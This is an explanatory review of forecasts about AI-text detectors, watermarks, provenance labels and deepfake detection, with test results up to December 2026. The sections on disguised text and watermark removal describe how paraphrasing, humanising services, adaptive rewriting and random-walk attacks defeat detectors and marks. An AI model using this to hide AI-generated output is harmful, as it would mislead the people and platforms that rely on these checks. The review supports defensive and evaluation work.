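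OpenAI had promised little, publishing the poor figures and the warnings from the start. But other people drew conclusions about the whole field from the failure. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI removes tool* (2023) quoted an Australian professor who wrote that if OpenAI couldn't detect AI text, there was "probably no hope for outsiders like Turnitin", a company that sells detection software to schools. Tests of the detectors then on sale were also discouraging. The online publication Indicator recalls a widely cited 2023 paper that tried 14 of them and found them "neither accurate nor reliable".

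### The argument that detection must fail

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (March 2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for pessimism about detection. It rests on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. For any collection of possible texts, there is some chance that a human text falls into it and some chance that an AI text does. TV is the largest difference between these two chances for any collection. It is 0 if human and AI text have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap.

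The texts that a detector flags are one such collection. The share of AI text it flags can therefore exceed the share of human text it flags by no more than TV:

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

The true positive rate also can't exceed 1. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, so adding up the highest permitted values across all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives

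AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. If TV is 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not much better than guessing. A school that will accept only 1% false positives faces a tighter limit still:

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text a detector can catch with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

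The inequality is a theorem, but it gives no prediction without a value for TV. The forecast that detection would get harder also assumes that TV shrinks as language models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can measure TV directly for real text, and offered two indirect tests. The first used an artificial language whose probabilities they knew exactly, and larger networks imitated it more closely. For the second, they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups, compared sequences of groups instead of words, and found that larger versions of the model were closer to human text.

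Both tests used models trained only to imitate human writing. Developers train chatbots further to give answers that people like, which can make their style less like ordinary human writing even as they become more capable. The GPT-2 result may therefore be weak evidence about later chatbots.

The same paper reports tests of detectors on AI text that another program had paraphrased. Paraphrasing lowered the AUROC of detectors based on predictability from 0.965 to 0.252, so they usually rated the paraphrased text as more likely to be human than text people had written. At a 1% false positive rate, OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector caught all the AI text before paraphrasing and 60% after.

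### The reply: collect more text

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the inequality but thought the conclusion too pessimistic, because a detector often has more than one short text to examine. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. For *n* independent texts from one source, the distance becomes

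TV<sub>*n*</sub> = 1 − exp(−*n* × *I* + smaller terms)

where *I* measures how much a single text gives away, and is above zero unless human and AI text are identically distributed. As *n* grows, TV<sub>*n*</sub> approaches 1 and so does the limit on AUROC. The number of texts needed grows roughly with 1/TV², so if the TV for a single text falls from 0.5 to 0.1, a detector needs about 25 times as many texts.

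Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of AI posts and 45% of human posts, and nothing else differs. The total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of post is then 0.1. Checking one post for the phrase gives an AUROC of 0.55, but counting how many of 100 posts from the same account contain it gives about 0.92.

In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two from the same source. Paraphrasing reduced detection by about 15%, but longer passages were still easier to detect.

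The reply accepts the theorem and applies it to a larger body of evidence. The pessimists' argument requires TV to become small for whatever the detector sees, whether that is one essay or a thousand posts. For the optimists to be right, some difference must remain, and the detector must have enough text that certainly comes from one source. A bot account can provide that, but a teacher with one essay may not have enough text, and a student who mixes their own sentences with a chatbot's breaks the assumption of a single source. Longer texts also help, though less than independent ones, because the sentences in an essay depend on each other.

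### Tests on undisguised text, 2025 and 2026

Later tests allow a rough check on the pessimists' premise. By the first inequality, TV is at least the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If a detector catches 90% of AI text and flags 1% of human text, TV is at least 0.89 for texts of that kind.

The first strong evidence came from human readers. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to judge 300 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the other half to match the titles and lengths of the human articles. Four readers who never used chatbots for writing did no better than chance on the first 60 articles. They were highly confident, but labelled 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written.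 Five readers who often used chatbots for writing judged all 300, and their majority vote was wrong on only one article.

Russell and colleagues found one excellent reader, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, so the result doesn't describe chatbot users in general. Even within this group, one reader caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer model. The vote flagged none of the 150 human articles, but by the rule of three, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 2%.

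Commercial detectors did about as well in a larger study. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and CVs, and had four recent models each write a counterpart to every one. Detectors score a text from 0 to 1, and with a cut-off of 0.5 the results were:

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, by model |
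|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |

Jabarian and Imas also report lower error rates for most cases, but they got these by choosing the best cut-off for each detector and genre on the same passages they used for the test, which a real user can't do. GPTZero objects that they read the wrong field of its output, and its own rerun reports 99.5% accuracy for GPTZero and 99.1% for Pangram. The companies dispute the ranking, but both products work well on this kind of text by either set of figures.

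The study also included an open-source RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2's output, like the one OpenAI released in 2019. Its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78 depending on the model and genre, and at a cut-off of 0.5 it wrongly flagged 95% of the human passages as AI-written. A type of detector that was 95% accurate in 2019 was too unreliable to use against the models of 2025. Developers had to replace it, as Solaiman and colleagues' warning implied, but better detectors were available.

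Detectors have so far kept up with the models of 2026. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a small check in which Pangram and GPTZero correctly labelled all 200 human texts and all 200 texts from recent models. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked seven detectors, with Pangram first, GPTZero second, and Originality.ai and a free, open-source detector tied for third.

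*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 1 December 2026) reported the largest test. It used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections to compare specialised detectors with general-purpose models that received one document and a prompt asking who wrote it. Pangram, a specialised detector, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Among 9,687 human-written English documents, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. The total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text in these collections is therefore at least about 0.97, so the premise that it would become small has not held for ordinary AI text.

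One of the researchers works at Pangram. The team also left documents out of the false positive count if they doubted that a person had written them, which is reasonable but may have removed some hard cases. Many of the collections are public, so the models could have seen them in training. To check, Desai and colleagues used 200 stories newer than the detectors' training data, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points. On news articles published after every model's release, Gemini flagged 0.5% of those that Pangram classified as human. Some of the flagged articles may have been AI-written.

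General-purpose models have quickly become good at detecting AI-written text. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) judged who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy, GPT-5.2 (2025) with 75% and Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) with 94%. As recently as May 2026, people mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written a story. Sadasivan and colleagues expected better models to write less detectable text, but better models have also been better at detecting it.

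### Disguised, edited and very short text

Detectors do worse when the writer tries to evade them. In June 2026 Epoch AI tested three detectors on 500-word passages that 99 authors wrote before ChatGPT's release, and on passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some AI passages came from a short, plain prompt. For others, the model read five samples of an author's work and then imitated the style.

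| Type of error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI text missed, plain prompt | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI text missed, imitated style | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| The same, scientific writing only | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

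Paraphrasing, which had badly weakened detectors in 2023, turned out to be a problem mainly for those that measure how predictable a text is. In Russell and colleagues' study, it cut the detection rate of Fast-DetectGPT, a successor to DetectGPT, from 100% to 57%, but Pangram and GPTZero still caught every paraphrased article. "Humanised" text, which is rewritten or prompted to avoid the usual signs of AI, was harder to detect. Of the humanised articles by o1-pro, the standard version of Pangram caught 90% and GPTZero 47%, while the expert readers' vote caught them all.

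Jabarian and Imas found a similar gap with StealthGPT, a commercial humanising service. GPTZero missed about half or more of the rewritten passages in most genres. Originality.ai missed around 5% of the longer passages and up to 21% of the shorter ones, and Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones.

All these tests used fixed methods of evasion. None had an attacker who kept rewriting a text until a particular detector classified it as human-written, which is closer to the adaptive attacks that defeated many image classifiers. Sadasivan and colleagues found that such an attacker could fool most of the detectors they tested within five tries. Nobody has published a comparable result for the newest commercial detectors in these studies, so their detection rates are best read as upper limits on how often they would catch a determined evader.

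People disagree about whether text that a person drafted and a chatbot then edited counts as AI-written. Desai and colleagues count it as AI prose if a model has edited it at all, even though the typical document in their most lightly edited set had 2% of its words changed. By this standard, even Claude Fable 5.2 was right about only 81% of AI-edited human drafts in the smaller sample. Pangram labels text as AI-written only above a certain amount of editing, so the researchers didn't score it on these documents. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found that even Pangram has a high false positive rate under some definitions of AI text, especially those that don't depend on where the text originated. Forecasters therefore need to state how much editing makes a text count as AI-written.

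Very short texts remain difficult to classify, as the theory predicts. On passages of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas measured AUROCs of 0.96 to 1 for Pangram and 0.78 to 1 for GPTZero, depending on the model and genre. Pangram's false positive rate rose to 2.5% for short restaurant reviews. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the passages.

### Non-native writers

Writers with a limited vocabulary tend to produce predictable sentences, which detectors based on perplexity can mistake for AI-written text. In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported that the detectors of the time were biased against non-native writers of English. The evidence that this has improved comes mostly from the companies that make detectors. Pangram reports a false positive rate on non-native writers of 0.032% for its own detector, based on 25,021 texts, and 1.1% for GPTZero's, based on 91 texts.

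The first figure comes from a large sample, but Pangram chose the texts. The second is based on a single mistake, so the true rate could plausibly be several times higher or close to zero. Neither figure covers essays that non-native writers draft themselves and then ask a chatbot to correct for grammar. Whether flagging such an essay is an error depends on the school's rules.

### How the forecasts scored

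| Forecast | Result by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Solaiman and colleagues, 2019: text from larger models will be harder to detect | True for the detectors of 2019, but newer ones catch nearly all undisguised text | Underestimated later detectors |
| Solaiman and colleagues, 2019: people will find AI text harder to recognise | Inexperienced readers were guessing by 2025, but experienced ones were nearly always right | Half right |
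| Zellers and colleagues, 2019: little defence against private generators | Outside companies detect them well | Underestimated detectors |
| Sadasivan and colleagues, 2023: detection will get harder as models improve | The reverse for undisguised text, but evasion still works some of the time | Underestimated detectors so far |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023: detection is nearly always possible with enough text from one source | A single article is usually enough | Right, and more cautious than necessary |
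| Australian professor, July 2023: "probably no hope" for outside companies | At least two companies had accurate detectors by 2025 | Underestimated detectors |

None of these forecasts had a deadline or a numerical probability. Solaiman and colleagues called it likely that people would find AI text harder to recognise, but that forecast was only half right, so it has no clear Brier score. The professor wrote "probably", and if that means anything above 50%, the forecast scores worse than an answer of 50% would have.

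Most of the mistaken forecasts about text detection were too pessimistic, unlike those about image classifiers and jailbreaks, where people expected too much of the defence. The pessimists were right that each detector would go out of date, but they underestimated how quickly developers could train new ones. Several also judged what was possible from the poor detection products of 2023.

The theoretical forecast could still come true, because someone could train a model specifically to imitate human writers, as Sadasivan and colleagues pointed out. Even a prompt can go some way towards this. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed 16 of the 33 passages that Gemini wrote when prompted to imitate scientific authors, and it flagged none of the human passages. For that kind of text, the inequality guarantees only that TV is above roughly 0.5. A better detector could catch most of what Pangram missed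 if TV is much higher than that, but no detector could do much better on a single passage if TV is close to 0.5.

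## Watermarks and provenance labels: feasibility, removal and adoption

Watermarks and provenance metadata require cooperation from the company whose model wrote the text, unlike detectors that judge a text by its wording. A forecast about them can be wrong because the marks are too easy to remove, because companies don't add them, or because platforms don't show them.

### How a text watermark works

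Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described the design that most later work starts from. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the watermark acts at each step:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which it would normally convert straight into a probability.
2. A program combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to pick a pseudorandom share *γ* of the vocabulary. These are the "green" tokens for this position only.
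3. The program adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, and the model then draws the next token as usual.

A bonus of 2 multiplies a token's odds by about 7.4 (e²). If the chance of picking a green token was 25%, the bonus raises it to 71%. But when one token is almost certain, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the bonus hardly changes anything. The watermark therefore builds up where the model has several plausible words to choose from.

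Anyone with the key can work out which tokens were green at each position and count how many appear in the text, without access to the model. In text written without the key, each token has a chance *γ* of being green. For a passage of *T* tokens, *g* of them green, the test is

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the number of green tokens under chance. In a passage of 200 tokens with *γ* = 0.25, chance alone would give about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the detector counts 100, then *z* = (100 − 50)/6.1, or about 8.2. The probability of getting a count that high by chance is well under one in a trillion.

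Kirchenbauer's team suggested flagging a text when its *z*-score is above 4, which wrongly flags about 3 human texts in 100,000. At that threshold, they detected 98.4% of 200-token passages that a small model had written in the style of news. Most of the misses were passages where the model had few plausible choices for the next word, often while repeating memorised text.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had worked out a different scheme during a stay at OpenAI. He presented it in November 2022, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. A secret function gives each candidate token a number *r* between 0 and 1, and the program picks the token with the highest value of

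*r*<sup>1/*p*</sup>

where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. Each token still wins with probability *p*, so the watermark doesn't favour any word on average. But the winners tend to have high values of *r*, which someone with the key can check. The detector adds up ln(1/(1 − *r*)) over the passage. Each token contributes 1 on average in ordinary text, and 1.5 if the model was choosing between two equally likely tokens. Over 200 such choices the total would be about 300 instead of 200, and chance typically moves it by only 14.

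Google's SynthID-Text has the same aim but chooses each word through a knockout tournament, in which secret scores decide which of several candidate words wins. Anthropic adopted a version of it in 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares the method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random to the players, but somebody who knows where in pi the game started can recognise the sequence afterwards.

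### Marks in images and files

An image has far more room for a hidden signal than a paragraph does. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes Google's system for images, video and audio, in which an encoder hides the signal and a decoder checks for it. Google designed the signal to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots.

Unlike a watermark, provenance metadata is stored alongside the content and doesn't change the pixels. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A camera or an AI program attaches a cryptographically signed note of how it made the file. If someone later alters the file without recording the change, the signature no longer matches. This makes the note hard to forge, but it can easily be lost because screenshots don't copy it and many websites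 delete metadata from uploads.

The absence of a watermark or provenance label proves very little. The file may be genuine, may come from a program that adds no mark, or may have lost its mark since it was made.

### Predictions about removal

OpenAI had a working watermarking prototype when Aaronson gave his lecture, and he said that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. He expected the signal to survive if someone added or deleted a few words or reordered some sentences, but not if another AI paraphrased the whole text. In an interview with Filan (2023) the following April, he described translation as a problem he had not solved.

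Kirchenbauer's team was more optimistic. They calculated that removing the watermark from a long text would require changing at least about a quarter of its tokens. In their example, *z* is still 6.3 after someone who knows the key changes 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way possible. Without the key, each change would do about half as much damage.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) made the most pessimistic forecast. It defines a strong watermark as one that an attacker with limited computing power can't erase without seriously damaging the quality of the output, and it proves that none can exist under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can tell whether an output is still a good answer to the request. The second is that the attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality and that, over many steps, can lead to nearly any other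 good answer.

The proof relies on a useful detector rarely flagging unmarked text, which means that only a small share of good answers can look watermarked. Someone who moves at random from one good answer to another for long enough will almost certainly reach one that doesn't look watermarked. This argument holds for any watermark design, even if the key is secret. Zhang's team also predicted that the proof's assumptions would become easier to satisfy as AI models improved.

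Both assumptions can fail. An attacker may be unable to judge whether a long technical answer is still correct after many changes, and some requests may have too few good answers, or answers too different from each other, for small changes to lead from one to another. The theorem also doesn't establish how much work removal takes. A student who has to run hundreds of rewriting steps might find it easier to use a model without a watermark. That model may write worse, though, and the proof allows the attacker to remove the watermark using weaker models than the one that wrote the text.

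Soheil Feizi, who co-wrote the 2023 paper arguing that AI text would become undetectable, went further than the theorem. He told WIRED that October that there was no reliable watermark and that his team had broken all of them.

### Results of removal tests

Zhang's team tested their argument on three text watermarks, including Kirchenbauer's, and removed all of them with only minor loss of quality. In a 2024 contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, the winning team removed 95.7% of the image watermarks with negligible damage to the pictures.

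Ordinary rewriting removes the watermark less thoroughly. In later tests of Kirchenbauer's kind of watermark, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 could still recognise passages that people had heavily paraphrased, using 800 tokens on average. Paraphrases tend to keep some phrases of the original, and a long text keeps enough of them for the detector to recognise it.

The most useful evidence comes from textGrain, a text watermark that OpenAI announced in October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports OpenAI's published test results in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. The detection rate was substantially lower for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. Changing a quarter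 of the words in a passage reduced the detection rate to 17%.

These figures are much worse than the 98.4% from 2023, and the real gap is larger because Kirchenbauer's threshold was far stricter. If the *z*-scores of marked passages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an 80% detection rate at 1% false positives implies an average *z* of about 3.2. At Kirchenbauer's threshold of 4, OpenAI's detector would then catch only about a fifth of the 200-token passages.

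Part of the difference is deliberate. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that OpenAI's method limits how far the key controls the choice of words, to reduce repetition. This keeps the text closer to what the model would otherwise have written but weakens the signal. The 2023 test also used a small model that continued news articles, whereas a modern chatbot may have fewer equally good words to choose from.

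Of the technical forecasts, Aaronson's has held up best. OpenAI's detector needs a few hundred tokens, as he expected, and Rijo reports that the watermark mostly disappears when someone rewords or translates the text. He was somewhat too optimistic about moderate editing, if "a few words here and there" can include changing a quarter of the words. Kirchenbauer's estimate of how much editing a watermark can survive was too high for the one OpenAI released, though its design is different.

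Zhang's team has also been right so far, by its own definition. Nobody has shown a watermark that resists a determined attacker, and no company now using text watermarks claims to have one. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its mark, but adds that the rewritten text is arguably no longer AI-generated. Those who concluded that watermarks were useless went too far, because many people never try to remove them.

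For undisguised text, a watermark may not be a better tool than a detector that works without one. At 400 tokens, OpenAI's watermark does slightly worse than the 97% that the best such detectors have reached, though the tests used different texts. The watermark has the advantages that its false positive rate can be calculated from a formula and that a positive result points to a particular company's model.

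### Predictions about adoption

In 2019 Gartner, a market-research firm, predicted that by 2023 blockchain would authenticate up to 30% of the world's news and video content, as a defence against deepfakes. A blockchain is a shared record that nobody can alter without being noticed, so a publisher could register a video there and let viewers check their copy against it.

A few news organisations tried this. The Italian agency ANSA began registering its stories in 2020, and the American broadcaster Fox launched a similar system in January 2024, just after Gartner's deadline. Nobody has measured the worldwide share, but it can't have been far above zero, because people upload hundreds of hours of video to YouTube every minute and no system was registering a noticeable part of it.

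Read as a forecast of 30%, Gartner's prediction was almost 30 points too high, though its actual wording, "up to 30%", is true of any share from zero to 30%. Gartner also expected blockchain to be the technology used, but news organisations, camera makers and AI companies mostly settled on C2PA, which relies on digital signatures and doesn't need a blockchain.

The other prominent prediction was a promise that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made to the White House in July 2023. As one of several voluntary commitments, they agreed to develop robust ways of marking AI-generated audio and visual content, through provenance data, watermarks or both. The commitment had no deadline and didn't mention text. But Reuters reported that the companies would watermark all forms of content, including text, and many readers probably expected that.

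### Images: wide adoption by a few companies

Google launched SynthID for images a month after the White House commitments. By May 2025 it had marked 10 billion pieces of content. The total had passed 180 billion by October 2026, according to *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026), which lists OpenAI and Nvidia among the partners using SynthID. The detector will "soon" cover Apple's models, according to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026).

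For more than two years, hardly anyone outside Google and its partners could check for these marks. In November 2025 Google let all users of its Gemini app check images, and soon afterwards videos. On 7 October 2026 it opened a standalone website that tests images, video and audio. Kohli (2026) announced the site in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. By then OpenAI had a public tool for checking images and audio from its own models. Google's site recognises only content from Google and its partners, so it does not flag fakes made with other programs.

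C2PA spread over the same period. OpenAI has attached it to images since 2024, according to its statement on European AI rules, and added SynthID in May 2026. Using both makes sense because metadata can record a file's history in detail but is easily lost, while a watermark holds little information but survives a screenshot. Leica sold the first camera with built-in C2PA in 2023, and Google put it in its Pixel 10 phones in 2025.

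Google and OpenAI, at least, kept fairly well to the wording of the White House commitment on images. But the commitment covered only the companies that signed it. Someone who wants to deceive people can use an openly available image generator and switch off any watermark it has.

### Text: delay until the law required it

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had had a text watermark ready for about a year but had not released it. Internal documents described the watermark as 99.9% effective on long enough passages. The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* summarises the argument inside the company, where releasing the watermark seemed responsible but could cost OpenAI money. In a survey of ChatGPT users, almost 30% said they would use the chatbot less if it watermarked its text and a competitor did not.

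OpenAI gave different reasons in public. In a statement quoted in BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool*, the company said that its watermark was accurate and could withstand local changes, but that bad actors could easily get around it by rewording or translating the whole text. It also worried about stigmatising non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. These concerns are reasonable, and the 2026 test results support the first. Both still applied in October 2026, when OpenAI released a text watermark anyway, but the EU AI Act was a new factor.

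The survey helps explain why a law made such a difference. A company that watermarks alone risks losing customers to competitors, even if those customers would accept a watermark that every company used. A legal duty on every provider removes most of that risk. OpenAI's choices fit this explanation, since its watermark is on by default only in the EU, and customers who build on its models elsewhere have to switch it on themselves.

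In August 2026, Anthropic announced its own text watermark for future Claude models. It applies worldwide because Anthropic doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit it by region. Readers shouldn't notice any change. When Google tested its SynthID-Text watermark on part of Gemini's traffic, users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers did not differ significantly.

OpenAI limits its watermark detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing missed watermarks and false positives. Anthropic has promised a detection service, but Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, noted in late November that most people still couldn't test a text for Claude's mark. Companies also have security reasons to restrict detection. An open detector would let evaders check whether they had succeeded, and a leaked key could let someone forge the mark on human-written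 text.

Separate keys also mean separate detectors. Suppose a teacher runs an essay through five companies' detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly flags a human-written essay is 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 5%.

Nearly four years passed between Aaronson's lecture, when a working prototype existed, and the arrival of a watermark in OpenAI's main product. A forecaster who heard in 2022 that the scheme worked and expected it in ChatGPT the next year would have been three years too early, even though the technology did work.

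### What people see on platforms

A mark helps ordinary viewers only if the platform reads it and shows them a label. Two tests from October 2025 suggest this was the weakest step. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few viewers look. The online publication Indicator published more than 500 AI-generated test posts on several large platforms, which correctly labelled about 30% of them.

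Neither test measured how often viewers see labelled content in normal use, and platforms may have improved since. But a low labelling rate on platforms undoes most of the progress made at earlier steps. If generators marked 95% of AI images and 95% of the marks survived the upload, a platform that labelled 30% of the images with surviving marks would show a label on only 27% of AI images.

Platforms have little commercial reason to do better. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the views of Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know that AI made it. He expects AI providers to need the platforms' cooperation to make marks visible. Some platforms have instead turned to tools that don't depend on marks. The newsletter service Substack has built in Pangram's detector, and LinkedIn is testing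 a button for reporting "AI slop" (Axios, *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, 2026).

Since August 2026, Google has let users remove the visible watermark from AI content, while the hidden one stays (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). Without the visible mark, viewers depend entirely on a detector or a platform's label. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) calls the general pattern "machine-only transparency", in which a company can fully meet its legal duty while a person who receives the image in a group chat doesn't learn that it is AI-generated.

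### Marking duties in law

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Organisations that use AI must tell people when they publish a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. AI providers with more than a million monthly users must include a hidden disclosure in what their systems produce, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment postponed these duties and added others for platforms and camera makers.

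| Duty | First scheduled | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| EU: mark the output of new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| EU: mark the output of systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| EU: disclose deepfakes and some AI text | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| California: AI providers' disclosures and detection tool | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| California: large platforms show provenance data | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
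| California: new cameras and phones offer provenance data | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 |

The EU's four-month delay came from a package of changes known as the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission had proposed a longer delay, until February 2027. The delay mattered because most of the chatbots and image generators in use in the summer of 2026 were already on the market. It ended on 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for ignoring the duty as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

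Legal deadlines are a kind of forecast, because legislators set them for when they expect companies to be able to comply. By that measure, the EU was four months too optimistic about existing systems, and California was seven months too optimistic about providers. Both errors are small compared with Gartner's, but legislators have an advantage over other forecasters because setting a deadline helps to bring about compliance.

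About 190 organisations have signed a code of practice on complying with the EU marking duty. Its drafters had to decide how short a text can be before marking it becomes pointless. Critics had argued that any watermark must make writing worse because it influences the choice of words. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the code sets the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. At that length, OpenAI's detector misses about a fifth of marked passages even before anyone edits them.

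A study for the European Commission (2026) called existing text-marking techniques promising after judging them by five criteria: effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability. In December 2026 they look weakest on accessibility and interoperability, since the public can't use the text detectors and each company has its own key. For images, the next test comes on 1 January 2027, when California will require large platforms to show users the provenance data that many of them ignored in 2025.

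## Deepfake detection: predicted defeat and measured accuracy

Deepfakes don't always carry a watermark, so platforms, journalists and banks also use detectors that judge a recording by its contents. Gartner (2017) predicted that AI-made fakes would outpace AI detectors by 2020, while officials at DARPA, the US military's research agency, thought defenders could gain the advantage. Later tests give some support to both views, because detectors tend to fail on fakes from new programs but often recover after training on recent examples.

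### What detectors look for

Early deepfakes mostly replaced one person's face with another's. A program generated a small square image of the new face, and other software pasted it into the original frame and smoothed the join. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes the errors this can cause. If the pasted area stops at the eyebrows, the face may end up with two pairs of eyebrows, and if the software aligns the face differently in each frame, it jitters. Detectors learn to find traces of the blending, including ones too faint for people to see.

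Some generators also leave regular patterns in the fine detail of an image. A detector can find these by separating the picture into frequencies, much as audio software separates low notes from high ones, or by measuring how each pixel flickers over time. Other detectors look for physiological signs. Skin changes colour slightly with each heartbeat, and a fake face may lack this change or blink unnaturally. If the video has sound, a detector can check whether the lips close when the speaker says "p" or "b".

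Like many text detectors, most deepfake detectors learn from labelled examples. *HumanForge* (2026) reports that, in tests on 16 generators, advanced detectors did well on the generator they had trained on because they had learned its fingerprints. A new generator leaves different fingerprints. Detectors that look for the join around a pasted-in face also can't find one in a fully generated video.

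In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), a detector trained on face manipulations from 2019 had an AUROC of 0.93 on one setting of Alibaba's Wan 2.2 video generator, 0.57 on Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 and 0.27 on Google's Veo 3.1. The score of 0.27 means that the detector usually rated Veo's fakes as more genuine than the real videos.

### Pessimistic and hopeful forecasts

Gartner predicted in 2017 that, by 2020, AI's ability to create "counterfeit reality" would outpace AI's ability to detect it, "fomenting digital distrust". Counterfeit reality was Gartner's name for convincing images, video, documents or sound of things that never happened. Gartner gave no probability and no way to measure "outpace". In the same press release, Gartner's Daryl Plummer said that detection already lagged behind creation, so the forecast may have meant only that this would continue.

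Hao Li, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who also ran a company making digital avatars, gave a more definite timeline. In September 2019 he showed a live audience a deepfake of Vladimir Putin. Axios' *Bogus Putin interview reveals a real deepfake threat* (2019) judged that the deepfake wouldn't fool anyone, but quoted Li's guess that deepfakes would be perfect in two to three years. By 20 September he had shortened this to between six months and a year, according to USC ICT's *Half A Year to a Year Away From ‘Perfectly Real’ Deepfakes* (2019). In WBUR's *Perfect Deepfake Tech Could Arrive Sooner Than Expected* (2019), he attributed the change to rapid technical progress. He was impressed by Zao, a Chinese app that could make a convincing face swap from a single photograph. He also predicted that "the best possible algorithm will not be able to distinguish" a perfect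 deepfake from real video.

DARPA was more hopeful. One of its detection programmes relies on generators making errors of meaning, such as mismatched earrings. According to DARPA's *Semantic Forensics*, a forger has to get every such detail right, while a defender needs to find only one or a few mistakes. DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (March 2024) announced that the technology was ready for the market. That August the programme's manager, Wil Corvey, was "bullish" that detection was keeping pace with creation, according to Axios' *Deepfakes are easy to make, but also easy to detect* (2024). DARPA's budget request for 2025 was more guarded, calling purely statistical detection methods "now insufficient" in a passage quoted in Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*.

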